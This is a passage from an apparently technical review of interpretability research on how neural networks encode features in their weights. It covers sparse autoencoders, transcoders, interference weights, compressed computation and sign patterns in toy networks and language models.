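The decoding part Dᵢ has one row per feature and reads the features from the previous layer's activations. The coding part Cᵢ has one column per feature and writes each feature onto the neurons of the codes where the layer will use it. For example, the coding part of the hand-built network for three clauses has identical columns for x3 and x6 because both belong on neurons 4 and 10.

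The embedded networks are a special case. If D1 exactly undoes the embedding, D1C0 is the identity matrix, and

W1C0 = C1D1C0 = C1

Multiplying by the embedding isolates the coding part. W1 alone doesn't determine the two parts, C and D, because CD equals (CA)(A⁻¹D) for any invertible matrix A. A trivial solution also always exists, in which C is the whole weight matrix and D is the identity. The proposal has content only if some factorisation has a coding part with clear codes and features that mean something.

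The next layer can't be treated in the same way, by multiplying W2 by W1, because there is a ReLU between them. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and a second-layer neuron receives its output with a weight of 3. The product of the weights is 3 for each variable, even though neither variable affects the output while x1 + x2 stays below 1.

| Variables that are on | Input predicted by the product | Actual input |
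|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 6 | 3 |

No constant can correct the prediction in every case, even if it corrects the case where both variables are on. The second layer receives the AND of the two variables, but the product still describes the variables separately.

If the intermediate features are known, one could turn on each clause by itself, record the hidden activations and use these vectors as the columns of a new embedding. This works only approximately, because the activations for two clauses together can differ from the sum of the activations for each alone. In the hand-built network, neuron 2 gives 1 when just one of its two clauses is true, but 3 when both are. The approximation is better for features that rarely occur together.

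In most deep networks, the intermediate features are unknown, and Adler and colleagues give no general algorithm for finding the factors. They suggest borrowing the features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to reconstruct the activations a of the first from a small number of active units:

z = ReLU(Ea + e), â = Sz + s

Training minimises the difference between a and â plus a penalty on the size of z, which keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of the decoder S is that feature's direction in activation space. Multiplying the next layer's weights by S therefore gives a table with one column per candidate feature, which can replace W1C0. (The names are confusing here. The autoencoder's decoder turns features into activations, so it takes the place of the embedding C0, not of the decoding part Dᵢ.)

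All of the autoencoder's mistakes carry over to the table, including any features it has missed, merged or split. The table also has no natural column order, since no formula determines which features belong together. Column matching could suggest groups, but those groups would need a separate test.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that this kind of multiplication can be informative in language models. These models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, where information moves between words, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which each have a hidden layer of neurons. The paper compares autoencoder features with the model's own weights, including those that control attention in the next layer, and tests the resulting predictions by removing features. It finds that some features mainly steer the next layer's attention. This is a useful precedent for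 reading features through weights, but the finding concerns attention, and the codes of Adler and colleagues would have to be in the MLPs.

An AND found among the features of a deeper layer may not come from training. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Kaarel Hänni and co-authors that in suitable random networks with one hidden layer, a readout built from the signs of the weights can recover the AND of every pair of inputs. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons. A wide random layer therefore contains many ANDs that no later layer uses.

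### Weights that exist only because space is short

A product such as W1C0 can be exact and still contain weights that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such weights, which appear when a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

Suppose an embedding places five features in two dimensions, evenly spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. A neuron that should respond only to f1 has weights that point in f1's direction. Its row in W1C0 is then

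1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The last four weights are by-products of the angles between the features. They affect the neuron, so the matrix is correct, but counting signs would give three positive weights where the network needed one. Two columns can also match because their features happen to lie close together.

Olah and colleagues at Anthropic consider two definitions of interference weights. One compares a weight with the value it would have if the features weren't compressed. The other measures how much deleting the weight raises the loss, and counts the weight as interference if the loss stays the same or falls. In a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the weights that mattered matched across two training runs, while the interference weights were independent.

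In a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The first network only compresses features and expands them again, while the second also has to apply a random matrix of connections between features. Neither task involves clauses. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting, with low confidence in every claim.

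Their comparison between runs could still be adapted to codes. Neurons have no fixed order, so comparing W1C0 row by row would be meaningless. The dot products between its columns have one entry per pair of features, so they can be compared directly. If an experimenter trains several networks on the same formula with different random embeddings, only matches that come from the formula, rather than from chance, should recur.

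In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later found interference in a real language model, a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained it without the normalisation steps that most transformers have, so that they could multiply its matrices together exactly, as with W1 and C0. The multiplication produced about 331 million weights between words or word pieces, positions, learned features and outputs.

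The largest direct weight from the piece "IN" favoured "utions" as the next piece, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight affected the predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN". Large weights weren't always misleading, since those of a feature for Chinese text favoured sensible continuations.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.3. Removing weights by size raised it much more. Clearing away the interference did not leave the sparse, readable network that Turner and colleagues had hoped for, because almost half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. They suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better filter. With so many helpful weights, a sign map used to look for codes in a real model would probably be crowded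 even without the idle weights.

### Compressed computation

The first network that seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, trained by Dan Braun and co-authors, is uncertain evidence that training produces shared codes in other tasks. It outperformed a network that ignores half of the ReLUs, but probably because other inputs were mixed into its target values. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) worked out where this mixture came from.

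The network used a random embedding and a connection that carried the inputs past the hidden layer. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so a little of every other input leaked into each output. The task was therefore equivalent to learning

y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where M is a matrix of these leaks. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M, even if they continued training a network that had already learned with it. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

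The "probably" in the title is fair because, as Shi and colleagues note, the curves come from single training runs without error bars. A solution built from M alone also reproduced the general shape of the results but not the trained network's loss. The finding is specific to this model. It removes one supposed example of computation in superposition, but doesn't show that training can't produce such computation.

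Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection that caused such a leak, so it can't explain the short shared codes they found. Every exponent they tried for the error from 2.5 to 8, not just the fourth power, spread the error almost evenly over the 100 inputs.

The codes have two effects that a sign map would not show. The outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, because shrinking every output also shrinks the false signals from shared neurons. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation among weights inside the codes.

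This is the best evidence of shared codes outside Boolean formulas, but the network is again small and has a single hidden layer. The network also does not always learn shared codes. When trained with squared error, it assigned neurons to only half of the inputs.

The task also affects whether to expect feature codes. *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem*, a different 2025 paper with a similar name, reports dense circuits for computing the AND of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and each input belongs to 99 of them. Adler and Shavit's 2024 construction gives an AND its own code only if each of its inputs belongs to at most roughly the fourth root of the total number of ANDs, which is about eight here. Matching columns shouldn't be expected in such a task, so the dense circuits aren't necessarily a counterexample to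 feature codes.

### Single neurons or groups in language models

If language models compute with shared codes, many of their features should be spread over several MLP neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared learned features with individual neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each feature has a direction for reading and a direction for writing. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7) with the corresponding directions of one neuron.

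Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features generally accounted for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. For the Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share ranged from 58% to 83%. In early layers, the share was often near zero.

This seems to be evidence against codes, at least in late layers, but its strength depends on how the cutoff would treat a code row. Suppose a positive neuron serves q clauses of two variables each, with a weight of 1 on all 2q variables. Its cosine with the direction of any one clause is 2/(√2 × √(2q)), or 1/√q. This is 0.71 for two clauses, which could pass the cutoff, and 0.5 for four, which would fail. Neuron features therefore indicate neurons with one or two dominant features, but they don't rule out other neurons helping to compute the same feature.

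Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, partly because the other features vary more between training runs. Their own counts are a reason for some caution about this argument. The table shows how many features recurred in a second run, for transcoders of different widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features among them |
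|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

In the widest transcoder, more than half of the recurring features did not match any single neuron. These features would be good places to look for codes, but they could also be diffuse combinations of many neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features directly from groups of neurons.

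The same comparison partly solves the problem of arbitrary output signs in neurons with gated activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two, one for positive activations and one for negative. When the neuron is strongly active, each half responds mainly to one direction and always pushes the output the same way. An analyst could sort these halves much as they would sort the positive and negative neurons of a ReLU network.

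Training a model to have few non-zero weights could make such maps easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found understandable explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such a model, compared with almost none in ordinary models. One neuron it examines has just nine non-zero input weights. However, the explanations cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

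### Signs in larger networks

Two papers from 2026 find a great deal of information in signs, but mostly in the signs of activations. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 540 image classifiers, including transformers. They recorded only whether each neuron's activation in the last hidden layer was positive, and classified new images by finding the training images with the most similar patterns. In large enough networks, this was about as accurate as the network itself.

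They then changed signs and sizes separately. Reversing 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about chance. Replacing every activation's size with a random number left residual networks, whose connections skip over layers, at 93–95% accuracy. The comparison is biased towards making signs look more important, because the researchers restored the original signs at every layer when they randomised sizes, but let the effects of reversed signs carry through to later layers. Simpler networks without skip connections lost 32–36 percentage points when sizes were randomised, unless they used tanh. The results support the idea that which neurons are active matters greatly, but they don't show whether inputs to the same feature have matching weights.

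*The Signs Were Always There* describes something closer to feature codes in a language model. It defines a concept as a set of dimensions in the residual stream (the list of numbers that all layers read from and add to) whose signs agree whenever the concept is present. Reversing those signs made the model less likely to produce words for the concept, while reversing a different set of the same kind did not. The effect appeared only when about 200 to 500 dimensions were reversed, so these sets are far larger than the codes in toy networks.

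The paper also uses weight signs to make a model write about a concept, by adding the signs that the concept's words share in the output weights. This worked in fluent text 60–77% of the time. However, these signs describe how the model produces words, not how a hidden layer combines two features into a new one, which a feature code is supposed to explain.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* mentions another indirect clue, a study that perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction specific to individual features. Overlapping codes in a deep network would need such correction because the small false signals from shared neurons could otherwise build up from layer to layer, but other ways of storing features might need it too.

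Nobody appears to have published a direct search for matching weight signs in a language model's MLPs. Pairs of neighbouring words would be a good place to start, because detecting a particular pair is an AND of two simpler features, the previous word and the current one. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such pairs. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right pair 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron almost never did. If the coding hypothesis applies, the directions for the two words should have matching weights on a shared set of neurons, and should match better than directions for the same words paired at random.
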